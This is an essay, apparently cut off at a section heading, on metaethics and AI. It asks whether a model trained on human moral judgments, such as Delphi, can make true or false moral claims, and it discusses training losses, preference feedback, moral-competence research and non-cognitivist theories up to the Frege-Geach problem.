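# Can a model trained on human moral intuitions make moral claims that are true or false?

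## The question and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what a moral sentence such as "lying is wrong" means, whether it can be true, and how anyone could know that it is. The speakers in its standard examples are people, but computer programs now produce such sentences too. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model named Delphi to predict people's ethical judgments. Given the input "killing a bear", Delphi outputs "it's wrong".

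Suppose a man makes a secret promise to a dying friend and breaks it after the friend dies. Nobody else ever learns of it. A hundred people read the story; seventy judge that he acted wrongly and thirty judge that he did not. They answer from moral intuition, meaning a judgment about a case that comes to mind without conscious inference. Engineers then train a model on the hundred answers by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the answers as well as possible. They type in the story, and the model outputs "it is wrong".

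If we say that the model judged the broken promise wrong, just as the seventy did, we assume that the seventy made a claim, that a claim of this kind can be correct, and that a program makes the same claim by producing the same words. Philosophers have long argued over the first two assumptions, and the third would need its own defence even if they settled both.

### Can it be true, is it true, and who has reason to believe it

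A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. The statement "The friend died in March" is truth-apt, but the command "Keep your promises!" is not, because a listener can obey or ignore it but it would be odd to reply "that's false." Whether the model's verdict "it is wrong" can be true or false depends on whether it is like the statement or like the command.

Even if a moral verdict is truth-apt, meaning that it can be true or false, it may still be false. Chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, which burning things supposedly gave off. The sentence "Phlogiston is escaping from the log" is meant to state a fact, but it is false because phlogiston doesn't exist. Calling a moral verdict "not true" is therefore ambiguous. The speaker may mean that it is neither true nor false, like a command, or that it is false, like the sentence about phlogiston.

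A sentence can be true or false even if nobody has a reason to believe it. The number of leaves on a particular oak at noon today is either even or odd, so "the number is even" is either true or false. But someone who hasn't counted the leaves has no reason to believe it, even if they guess "even" and happen to be right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* makes a similar separation in its account of moral scepticism, the view that there is no moral knowledge. A sceptic can deny that moral judgments are beliefs, that they are ever true, or that they are ever justified. A person can consistently hold that some moral judgments are objectively true and that no one is justified in making any of them. According to the entry, objectivity makes justification harder, because everyone can be mistaken about facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. In the promise example,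 an argument that the model's training gives nobody a reason to trust its verdict would therefore leave open whether the verdict is true.

### Describing moral judgments and making them

Descriptive ethics studies what people judge right and wrong. Normative ethics studies what is right and wrong, and so how people ought to act. Anyone can check the descriptive claim "Seventy of these hundred people judge the act wrong" by counting the answers, but counting them does not obviously check the normative claim "The act is wrong."

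*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), a reply to the Delphi project, draws a similar contrast. Surveying the judgments of different populations describes what they think, whereas a moral judgment prescribes how an action or a state of the world ought to be. The paper also notes that the difference matters when people disagree. A descriptive study can record seventy answers of "wrong" and thirty of "not wrong" without contradiction, but a normative system that contained both verdicts on the same act would contradict itself.

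A model's descriptive accuracy is how well its verdicts match the actual judgments of a specified group of people, and measuring it requires no moral theory. The verdict "It is wrong" matches the judgments of seventy of the hundred people. The group must be specified because the same verdict would match poorly with another hundred people, most of whom saw nothing wrong in breaking the promise.

The wording of a sentence does not always show whether it is about morality. Talat and colleagues give the example of "should I do my homework?", which can be about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals, or what the rules require. They count only the question about rules as a candidate for ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) says that it is very hard to specify exactly which claims are moral, and that the debate has to move back and forth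 between an intuitive sense of which ones are and contested accounts of what they have in common. Claims about promises are a safe place to start, since the entry's opening example is a man's obligation to keep one.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers pass from sentences joined by "is" to sentences joined by "ought" without explaining how the second kind could follow from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes several readings of this complaint. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, Hume means that no normative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. On that reading, "seventy of a hundred people judge it wrong" does not by itself entail "it is wrong". The inference needs another premise, such as "whatever most people judge wrong is wrong", and that premise is normative.

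### Sentences and states of mind

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs and that moral sentences are truth-apt, meaning they can be true or false. Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are not beliefs and that moral sentences do not describe facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes each view's claim about judgments from its claim about sentences.

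The semantic thesis is about sentences. According to cognitivists, "breaking the promise was wrong" ascribes a property to an act, much as "the promise was secret" ascribes secrecy to a promise. They hold that the moral sentence has truth conditions, meaning that some possible state of affairs would make it true. Non-cognitivists reply that the grammatical similarity is misleading. In their view, the moral sentence does not ascribe a property to anything, so it has no truth conditions of the ordinary substantial kind.

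The psychological thesis is about the mind of the person who judges. A belief represents things as being a certain way and is mistaken if they are not that way. Cognitivists hold that the seventy believe the man acted wrongly in the same sense that they believe his friend died. Non-cognitivists hold that the seventy are in a state more like desire or disapproval. People can share such a state or feel it strongly, but it cannot be accurate or inaccurate, because its function is not to represent the act.

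Most non-cognitivists accept both theses, though some philosophers accept only one, and many current versions of non-cognitivism are milder than the theses suggest. Some non-cognitivists say that moral sentences primarily express attitudes and secondarily express beliefs. Others allow that a moral sentence can be true, but only in the sense that calling it true is just asserting it again. Non-cognitivists agree that "it is wrong" means something, but they disagree about what it means.

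Subjectivism is easy to mistake for non-cognitivism, since both link moral sentences to attitudes. Subjectivists hold that moral sentences are true or false and that the attitudes of some person or group make them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a football fan who can either boo the referee or say "I dislike that referee". If the fan secretly admires the referee, his statement is false, but his boo is only insincere. A simple subjectivist account treats "that was wrong" like the fan's statement, while some non-cognitivists think it is much more like the boo.

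In the promise example, who speaks truly depends on whose attitudes count. If "wrong" means "I disapprove of it", then all hundred people speak truly, provided they are sincere, because each reports only their own attitude. The seventy and the thirty therefore do not actually disagree. If "wrong" means "most of us disapprove of it", where "us" refers to the hundred, then the survey shows that the thirty are mistaken, assuming that people who judge an act wrong also disapprove of it.

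### Realism, subjectivism and error theory

Subjectivists are cognitivists, and so are the defenders of two other views. One is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism says that only some accounts include the independence condition. The encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism calls realism without the condition minimal and realism with it robust. The robust version is the traditional one, and the independence condition separates it from subjectivism. The anti-realism entry illustrates the contrast with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people think but is worth $1,000 only because of what people think. Robust realists hold that the wrongness of breaking the promise is like the diamond's being made of carbon, so the act would be just as wrong if all hundred people changed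 their minds.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral sentences are truth-apt, but deny that anything has the properties those sentences ascribe. The usual comparison is with an atheist's view of religion. The atheist thinks that someone who says "God loves you" is trying to state a truth and fails because there is no God. Similarly, an error theorist thinks that the seventy are trying to state a truth about the broken promise and fail because there is no such property as wrongness. The thirty also fail if they say that the man had a moral right to break his promise, since that sentence ascribes a moral property too. But the bare denial "it is not the case that the act was wrong" is true if nothing is wrong, so a careful statement of error theory covers only sentences that ascribe a moral property.

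| View | Are moral sentences truth-apt? | Are any of them true? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes | Yes, independently of what anyone thinks of them |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes, when the relevant people have the relevant attitudes |
| Error theory | Yes | None that ascribes a moral property |
| Non-cognitivism | No, or only in a thin sense | No, or only in a thin sense |

The table leaves out relativism because it answers a different question, which is whether the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism regards it as a confusion to treat relativism as the opposite of realism, as people often do. Its example is someone who is both a relativist and a realist because they think that different duties bind different social castes and that this is simply how the universe is.

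Philosophers disagree about which row is right. *Survey Results* reports a 2020 poll by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Of the 1,636 philosophers who answered the question on moral judgment, 69.25% accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 20.72% non-cognitivism. Of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism, 62.07% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26.12% anti-realism. The other answers were grouped as "other", and the figures need not sum to 100 because respondents could endorse more than one option.

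A more detailed question went to fewer people, of whom 1,024 answered. Of these, 31.64% chose naturalist realism, on which moral facts are part of the natural world, and 26.56% chose non-naturalism, on which they are not. Another 20.80% chose constructivism, roughly the view that moral truths exist but are in some way of our own making. Expressivism, the form of non-cognitivism that explains the meaning of moral sentences by the attitudes they express, drew 10.64%, and error theory drew 5.27%. Because the two questions had different options and different sets of respondents, little can be concluded from the fact that the expressivist share is only about half the non-cognitivist share on the broader question. The results support only the broad conclusion that most philosophers accept cognitivism, about one in five rejects it, and those who accept it disagree about what would make a moral sentence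 true.

### When the speaker is a machine

As a first approximation, it is reasonable to ask whether a verdict from one of the seventy people states a truth (or at least tries to) or merely expresses an attitude. Everyone in the debate agrees that the person's words express a state of mind, and the two sides disagree about whether that state is a belief or something more like disapproval. The same choice may not fit the model's verdict, because it assumes that there is a mind behind the words.

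The psychological theses of cognitivism and non-cognitivism concern speakers who have beliefs and attitudes, and we cannot assume at the outset that the model has either. The training process rewarded the model for matching a set of survey answers, called its training target, and the model now produces a sentence that fits most of those answers. These facts do not establish that the model believes the act was wrong or that it disapproves of the act. If it does neither, both theses misdescribe it. Even a speaker who has beliefs and attitudes can utter a sentence without expressing any of them, as an actor does when announcing on stage that the king is dead.

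The semantic theses are easier to apply to a model. English speakers gave the sentence "It is wrong" its meaning long before anyone built the model. If cognitivists are right about that meaning, a reader who believes the sentence when a model produces it believes something true or false, whatever happened inside the model. Whether the model itself has made a claim is a separate question. A subjectivist who takes "It is wrong" to mean "I disapprove of it" has a problem even before that question, because it is unclear whom "I" refers to when a program produces the sentence.

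## How human moral judgments become a model's verdicts

To get from a hundred people's judgments about a broken promise to a model that outputs "it is wrong", researchers choose the cases and respondents, word the question, combine the answers, convert them into labels, train the model on the labels and program it to turn its internal numbers into words. Each of these decisions can change the verdict, and researchers can make all of them without finding out whether breaking the promise was wrong.

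### Cases, respondents and questions

Most of the training data for Delphi, the model that outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", came from a dataset named Social Chemistry. According to Jiang and colleagues, its situations come from two Reddit forums, as well as an advice column and a collection of short stories. On one of the forums, "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Paid online workers then wrote rules of thumb about the situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. ETHICS, another of Delphi's sources, contains only cases chosen because they do not divide people, and excludes dilemmas such as mercy killing. It would probably exclude the broken promise too, since thirty people in a hundred disagree with the majority.

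Psychologists often study moral judgment with case vignettes, short stories about an act that end with a request for a verdict. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) describes one that Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues used in 1993. A car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. Nobody suffers, so a respondent who calls the act wrong presumably objects to something other than harm. Haidt's team found that people in the United States and Brazil whose morality centred on harm and personal autonomy were unlikely to condemn such acts, unlike people who gave more weight to community or divinity.

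A vignette measures a person's verdict on one act under one description. Researchers can also change a detail and see whether the verdict changes. For example, people are more willing to accept pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers towards one man than pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. The medium can also affect the verdict. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in text.

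The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures, more generally, how much weight people say they give to each of five "foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). In the first half, respondents rate how relevant fifteen considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the second half, they rate how far they agree with fifteen statements, such as "I am proud of my country's history." Each half has three items for each foundation. The resulting profile contains no verdict on any particular act. Someone could score high on loyalty and still excuse the man who broke his promise, perhaps because they think the dead no longer have a claim to it.

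### From a hundred answers to one number

Suppose that engineers train the model on all hundred answers to the promise story. The model assigns a probability p to the answer "wrong" and 1 − p to "not wrong", and training adjusts it to reduce a penalty called the loss. A common choice is the logarithmic loss. For each person who said "wrong" the penalty is −log p, and for each person who said "not wrong" it is −log(1 − p). The penalty therefore grows as the model assigns less probability to the answer that the person actually gave. If a share q of the people said "wrong", the expected loss per answer is

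L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It equals zero when q(1 − p) = p(1 − q), which simplifies to p = q. The derivative of the slope, q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)², is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the curve has a single lowest point at p = q.

In the promise example, q is 0.7, so the model's expected loss is lowest when it assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.7. The middle column of the table gives the expected loss, calculated with natural logarithms, at several values of p.

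| Probability p for "wrong" | Loss when training on all 100 answers | Loss when training on one majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

For the right-hand column, the engineers take a majority vote and train the model on the single label "wrong". This amounts to setting q to 1, so the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. The label leaves out the thirty dissenters, and it would have been the same if the vote had been 51 to 49 or unanimous.

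Even when a model is trained on all the answers, its output may not show readers that people disagreed. If the program prints only the more probable answer, a model that assigns "it is wrong" a probability of 0.7 will output "it is wrong" every time. The probability still reflects the disagreement, and engineers could print it too.

Real training differs from this calculation because the model uses the same internal numbers for a huge number of cases, many of which have only one or a few answers. It therefore cannot match the share for each case separately. It fits patterns across cases, and its probability for a new story is at best a good estimate of how similar respondents would answer. Talat and colleagues assumed that Delphi's makers had used a loss of this kind. They concluded that a good model of the data would give roughly the same spread of judgments as a poll of the same population,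 and they saw no reason to expect it to do more.

No term in the formula represents whether the act is wrong. Suppose that moral realism is true and seventy people say the man acted wrongly. Training pushes p towards 0.7 whether they are right or mistaken. A realist might reply that people's answers depend at least a little on the moral facts, so q carries some information about those facts. Even if so, that information comes from the respondents, and training only passes it on.

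### Delphi and its Norm Bank

Delphi, which first appeared in October 2021, was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments built from existing datasets. People made far fewer of these judgments themselves. Workers for one of the datasets, Social Chemistry, wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb, which Jiang and colleagues expanded into more than 1.4 million training examples by adding context, rephrasing statements as questions and reversing judgments. From the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", for instance, they generated the statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind".

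The ETHICS dataset gives each act only one of two labels, so Delphi's developers added a phrase such as "it's good" from a list they had written by hand. Delphi may therefore output a phrase that no respondent chose.

Not every judgment in the Norm Bank is recognisably moral. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly unethical. Delphi's makers deliberately included judgments about social conventions as well as moral norms, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between the two. That may be a good reason to collect both, but as a result readers cannot assume that a negative verdict from Delphi is a moral one.

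The team took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on general text and common-sense questions, and trained it on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later account of the project by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, reports that Delphi's outputs match the labels on unseen Norm Bank examples 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

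The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on more than a million labelled examples from the same source, while GPT-4 was given none. The older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when the team put thirty examples in its prompt. Some of GPT-4's shortfall may therefore reflect a lack of exposure to the Norm Bank's conventions rather than a lack of information about what people think.

The 92.8% is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. It appears to be the average of two human ratings, since crowdworkers found 91.2% of Delphi's free-form answers and 94.3% of its yes/no answers plausible. People can find an answer plausible without giving it themselves, and some of the thirty who excuse the broken promise might well call "it is wrong" plausible. When Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi's classification of free-form cases as good, discretionary or bad with the labels in the data,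 the two matched in 80.4% of cases. The figure rose to 93.5% when they counted "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer.

High descriptive accuracy of either sort holds only for the population that supplied the labels, which Jiang and colleagues describe as mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They present Delphi as a description of such people's judgments and release the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgments about many cases and looking for the patterns behind them. Rawls later argued that moral theory must "work from both ends", using principles to correct judgments and judgments to correct principles. The team say that Delphi does not complete this method, called reflective equilibrium. They also leave open whether the method could justify a moral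 conclusion, which they say would take further argument.

Delphi's developers openly report its failures. In one test, they combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or homeless people or people from countries such as North Korea. When the sentences said that people "should have" the right, the disagreement rate fell to 0.2%. The first wording can be read as a description of how the world is, so some of the errors may come from the ambiguity between "is" and "ought".

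Other failures are harder to excuse. Delphi outputs "normal" for eating with the left hand in India, where many people find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues report that it outputs "okay" for practising the drums at 12:15pm and "rude" for 12:30pm, and "okay" for committing genocide "if it creates jobs". It outputs "cruel" for torturing a cat in secret but "okay" for doing so "if others don't see it". The man's promise was also secret, so Delphi's verdict on it might depend on how the user worded the secrecy, and it would be unwise to trust it.

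### The dispute over describing and prescribing

Talat and colleagues reject the claim that Delphi only describes people's moral judgments. They argue that any system that outputs moral judgments creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend. A user who types in a situation and reads "it's wrong" has received a prescription. They also argue that nobody is accountable for that prescription, because a crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgment but can't control how the model uses it, and the model can't be held responsible.

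Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from thousands of people since 1981. The survey's staff publish the dominant answers in each country without endorsing them, and readers can treat Delphi's outputs the same way. Claiming that everyone ought to agree with the dominant answers would require a further argument, which the team do not offer. They also answer the complaint that conflicting judgments make poor material for a moral system. A method for reaching consistent principles can start from inconsistent inputs, and moral philosophers routinely start from intuitions that clash.

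The second reply is good, although Delphi has no procedure for resolving the clashes. The survey analogy is weaker. A survey report gives the percentage of people in a country who call an act wrong, while Delphi outputs only "it's wrong". The analogy would hold if Delphi's makers had programmed it to print "most of our respondents would call this wrong". Talat and colleagues are therefore right about the sentence the user reads, but it does not follow that Delphi itself has judged anything.

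It is unclear whose moral views Delphi describes. Fraser and colleagues looked for general principles behind its outputs by rewriting psychological questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, into statements that Delphi could classify. Care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. Delphi agreed with every item implying that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none implying that it is acceptable to harm some people for the greater good. The researchers say this profile resembles the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the annotations. They inferred some of the annotators' characteristics from what is known about online workers in general, because the datasets contain little information about the people who labelled them.

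Delphi's verdicts on vignettes fit its questionnaire profile less well. It output "It's ok" for pulling the switch that diverts the streetcar, although it had rejected every questionnaire item that permits harm for a greater good. The researchers had predicted from its emphasis on autonomy that it would accept Haidt's five harmless stories, but it classified them all as wrong. It gave the same verdict on eleven of sixteen acts that merely break a convention, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. The questionnaire scores are themselves shaky, because in one part of the test Delphi agreed with all the original statements and with rewordings of them. The researchers could find differences only by counting how often it rejected mild opposites such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history."

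Its output on abortion shows how a majority label hides a minority. According to press reports, an early version output "It's murder", while the version that Fraser and colleagues tested output "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that they cite, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. Neither output shows this split. Fraser and colleagues also ask whether we could work out how a machine should act from knowing that 70% of annotators call an act right and 30% call it wrong. We could not do so from that alone, because of the gap between "is" and "ought" that many readers find in Hume.

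### Verdicts from pretraining and feedback

A person with a moral question is now more likely to ask a general chatbot than a specialised system like Delphi. A chatbot can produce moral verdicts without anyone compiling a Norm Bank for it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. The loss is again logarithmic, but there are many thousands of possible continuations instead of two answers. Sermons, court rulings, novels and forum arguments all contain moral verdicts, so a model that predicts such text well also predicts what people tend to write about broken promises.

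Pretraining text isn't chosen to represent a population, as a survey sample is. Someone who posts online every day has far more influence on the model than someone who never does, and the model is trained to predict a villain's speech in a novel just as it is trained to predict a judge's opinion. It also learns that different verdicts follow different openings, so at this stage it may have no single verdict on the promise. The mix of texts still seems to affect the verdicts a model gives. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the research group MINT Lab at the Australian National University, reports that Liu and colleagues found that models trained on English stressed personal autonomy, while models trained on Chinese gave priority to family and social cohesion.

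Engineers then adjust the model with feedback. In a common version, people say which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If the scores are a and b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Suppose 70% of raters prefer the answer that condemns the man. By the same derivation as for the hundred survey answers, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of that preference is 0.7, which means that answer scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other. Engineers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores.

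That last stage can turn a moderate majority into near-certainty. The condemning answer has the higher score, so a chatbot trained only to maximise the score gives it every time, even though three raters in ten preferred the other one. Engineers usually limit this by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier outputs. There is some evidence that chatbots exaggerate human preferences in practice. MINT Lab reports that, on dilemmas about self-driving cars, Ahmad and Takemoto found preferences in GPT-4 with a strength above 0.9 on a scale where the human figure was about 0.6. Feedback training could explain the difference, but the comparison does not show that it does.

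Raters may choose an answer for its tact or clarity as well as its moral verdict, and the training score then rewards all three. Some developers write down principles and have another model use them to compare answers. This changes the training target but adds no measurement of whether an act is wrong.

### Imitation and competence

A model's verdict may match that of the seventy because the model detects what they object to, which is that the man had given his word to someone who relied on it. Or it may match because "broke", "promise" and "dying" tend to appear near "wrong". Both explanations predict the same output on the original story. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. It credits Haas and colleagues with the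 term "facsimile problem" for the risk that a model copies the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which the telltale words don't match the relevant facts, but for years they rarely used any. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the ethical competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' answers. Almost all used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features, and the survey found only one that supplied a raw stream of information. In 66 papers the test cases were fixed, so newer models may have been trained on them.

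Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this packaging in *Discerning What Matters*. They scored answers on five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and recognising when information is missing. In their first experiment, which used standard ethical vignettes, language models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored significantly higher than the human participants on four of the five abilities, according to MINT Lab, where Kilov works.

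In the second experiment, the team wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and didn't use morally loaded language to point them out. Several models now did significantly worse than people, and the performance of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell sharply on identifying the relevant features. The promise story could be rewritten in a similar way. A standard vignette says that a man broke a promise. In the harder version, a long account of his week might mention that he once nodded when his friend asked him to keep some letters, and that on Thursday he cleared out the garage. Noticing the connection between these details is most of the moral reasoning needed to reach a verdict, and the standard vignette makes it unnecessary by stating that connection outright.

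Other results summarised by MINT Lab also suggest that models rely on surface cues. Yuan and colleagues found that leading models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60 to 80% of the time. Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a set of vignettes based on the same foundations. Questionnaire answers accounted for 17 to 38% of the variation in people's judgments of the vignettes, but only 1 to 10% of the variation in the models' judgments. A model's endorsement of loyalty in general therefore barely predicted its verdict on a disloyal act. The human figures are not high either, so someone can be a competent moral judge without consistently applying the values they profess.

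Fränken and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 and Claude 2 followed two human patterns when given new, computer-generated dilemmas, which make memorised answers less useful. Both models rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end than when it was a side effect, and both distinguished avoidable from unavoidable harm. Systems of that generation apparently tracked some morally relevant features when a case presented them clearly, but often missed them when it did not. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what newer systems can do.

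Researchers also disagree about what moral competence is. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), it is contested whether the term applies to language models at all, and they lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The five abilities that Kilov and colleagues scored demand less than that. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, they scored the models against an ethicist's answers. A model could in principle get a perfect score by predicting which features an ethicist would pick out. This is harder than predicting what seventy crowdworkers would say, but it is still a prediction about people. The same paper proposes dropping the human baseline and looking for structural conditions instead. That would avoid the dependence on ethicists, but a set of moral judgments can be well structured and still be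 false.

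## What moral sentences mean if they express attitudes

Non-cognitivists deny that the seventy describe the broken promise when they call it wrong, so they have to explain what else the word "wrong" contributes. They have had plausible explanations for short sentences such as "it was wrong" since the 1930s. Longer sentences such as "if it was wrong, he will regret it" have been much harder to explain, and most recent work on the theory tries to do so.

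### Ayer, Stevenson and Hare

Emotivism is the view that moral sentences mainly express the speaker's feelings and perhaps also arouse similar feelings in the hearer. In *Moral Non-Cognitivism and the Grammar of Morality*, Blome-Tillmann quotes the best-known statement of this view, which the British philosopher A. J. Ayer published in 1936. Ayer claims that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states exactly the same fact as "You stole that money". He says that adding "wrongly" is like saying the shorter sentence "in a peculiar tone of horror". The speaker's tone expresses disapproval without reporting it, as a football fan's boo does.

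Ayer wanted this result because he was a logical positivist. Positivists held that a sentence states a fact about the world only if experience can count for or against it. Moral claims did not seem to pass that test, yet people plainly use them to say something. Emotivism explained how they could be useful without stating facts. Few philosophers are positivists now, so emotivism needs other support.

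The simplest form of subjectivism implies that the seventy and the thirty don't disagree. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson avoided this result by pointing out that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. Suppose two executors agree on every fact about a house, but one wants to sell it and the other wants to keep it. Neither has said anything false, but at most one can get their way. Stevenson's account allows the seventy and the thirty to disagree in this sense, even if they agree about everything that happened. He thought moral disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement, which is why evidence is often relevant to them. For example, some of the seventy might stop disapproving if they learned that the friend had released the man from his promise.

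In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson also set conditions that any definition of "good" must meet. One rules out defining it by other people's approval, because a person can recognise that the majority approve of something without being more inclined to favour it. Another is that scientific method alone must not be able to settle what is good. As he put it, "Ethics must not be psychology." By these standards, a survey result could inform a moral judgment but could not be one.

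Prescriptivists compare moral sentences to commands instead of exclamations. Rudolf Carnap, another positivist, called a value statement "a command in a misleading grammatical form" and concluded that there is no moral knowledge or moral error. R. M. Hare also compared moral judgments to commands but rejected Carnap's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare held that moral judgments are universal prescriptions. Anyone who calls the broken promise wrong prescribes against every relevantly similar act, no matter who does it or when. If one of the seventy would happily break such a promise himself, he must either find a relevant difference between the cases or withdraw his judgment. Hare could therefore explain how people can reason about morality, which Carnap could not.

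Hare supported the comparison with an argument about translation. When we look for a foreign word that means "good", we care most about whether its users generally rely on it to guide their choices. We would still translate it as "good" even if they applied it to very different acts than we do.

### The arguments for non-cognitivism

People who judge an act wrong usually have some motivation to avoid it. Non-cognitivists often argue that this connection is necessary, a claim known as motivational internalism, and add Hume's view that no belief can motivate anyone without a separate desire. If both claims are true, a moral judgment can't be just a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes beliefs and desires as differing in direction of fit, meaning that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are for the world to fit them. Philosophers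 dispute both premises, and the argument needs the strong version of internalism, because if only rational people have to be motivated by their moral judgments, those judgments could still be beliefs.

A second argument starts from disagreements that remain even when both people know all the facts. The philosopher Allan Gibbard uses the example of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. Two people can fully understand this and still disagree about whether it is rational to confess. They don't seem to disagree about the facts or about the meaning of "rational", so perhaps they disagree in attitude.

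Gibbard's argument doesn't rule out a factual disagreement, because wrongness might be a natural property that people fail to recognise under its scientific description. People knew a great deal about water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O, and they could not have worked that out from the meaning of the word. If wrongness is similar, two people could know every scientific fact about the broken promise and still have a factual disagreement about whether it was wrong. The same gap appears in G. E. Moore's open question argument, which says that however fully someone describes an act in non-moral terms, a competent speaker can still ask whether it is good. That may show that "good" doesn't mean the same as the description, but it doesn't show that the two refer to different properties. Gibbard's argument is left with the point that the two people disagree about what to do, which brings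 us back to motivation.

Non-cognitivism also assumes little. It requires only people, acts and attitudes, with no additional property of wrongness and no special faculty for detecting it. It can explain why two acts that are alike in every other respect can't differ morally, since on Hare's view anyone who condemns one of them has already prescribed against the other. But a realist who identifies wrongness with a natural property can assume just as little and give the same explanation. Error theorists do without moral properties too, but they have to say that all seventy are mistaken. Non-cognitivists differ from both in claiming to do without moral properties while leaving ordinary moral thinking intact. That claim holds only if their theory can account for the way people ordinarily reason.

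### The Frege-Geach problem

Consider this argument:

1. Breaking the promise is wrong.
2. If breaking the promise is wrong, getting your brother to break it is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to break it is wrong.

The argument is obviously valid, because nobody can consistently accept the first two lines and reject the third. But one of the thirty who doesn't disapprove of breaking the promise could still accept line 2, thinking only that if breaking it were wrong, getting someone else to break it would be wrong too. So the words "breaking the promise is wrong" don't express disapproval in line 2. If their meaning in line 1 is to express disapproval, they mean something different in line 2, and the argument equivocates. Woods (2017), in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, compares this to inferring that Barclays is the shore of a body of water because Barclays is a bank and banks are shores.

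Cognitivists can easily explain why the argument is valid. They say that the words have the same content in both lines, and that the speaker asserts this content in line 1 but only supposes it in line 2. Peter Geach, who raised the problem in the 1960s, credited Gottlob Frege with the point that a thought can keep its content whether or not anyone assents to it. Emotivists can't use the cognitivists' explanation because they explained "wrong" by what a speaker does in asserting the sentence, and in line 2 the speaker isn't asserting it. The same problem arises for "Was it wrong?", "I wonder whether it was wrong" and "It wasn't wrong".

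Hare's comparison of moral sentences with commands is of limited help, because moral sentences can appear in either half of a conditional. Woods points out that English allows a command in the second half, as in "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one," but not in the first, since "If get me a beer, there's beer" makes no sense.

A solution should show how the meaning of a long sentence depends on the meanings of its parts, because simply declaring the argument valid is not enough. It should also cover sentences that mix moral and factual claims, such as "Either breaking the promise was wrong or the friend had released him from it."

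### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

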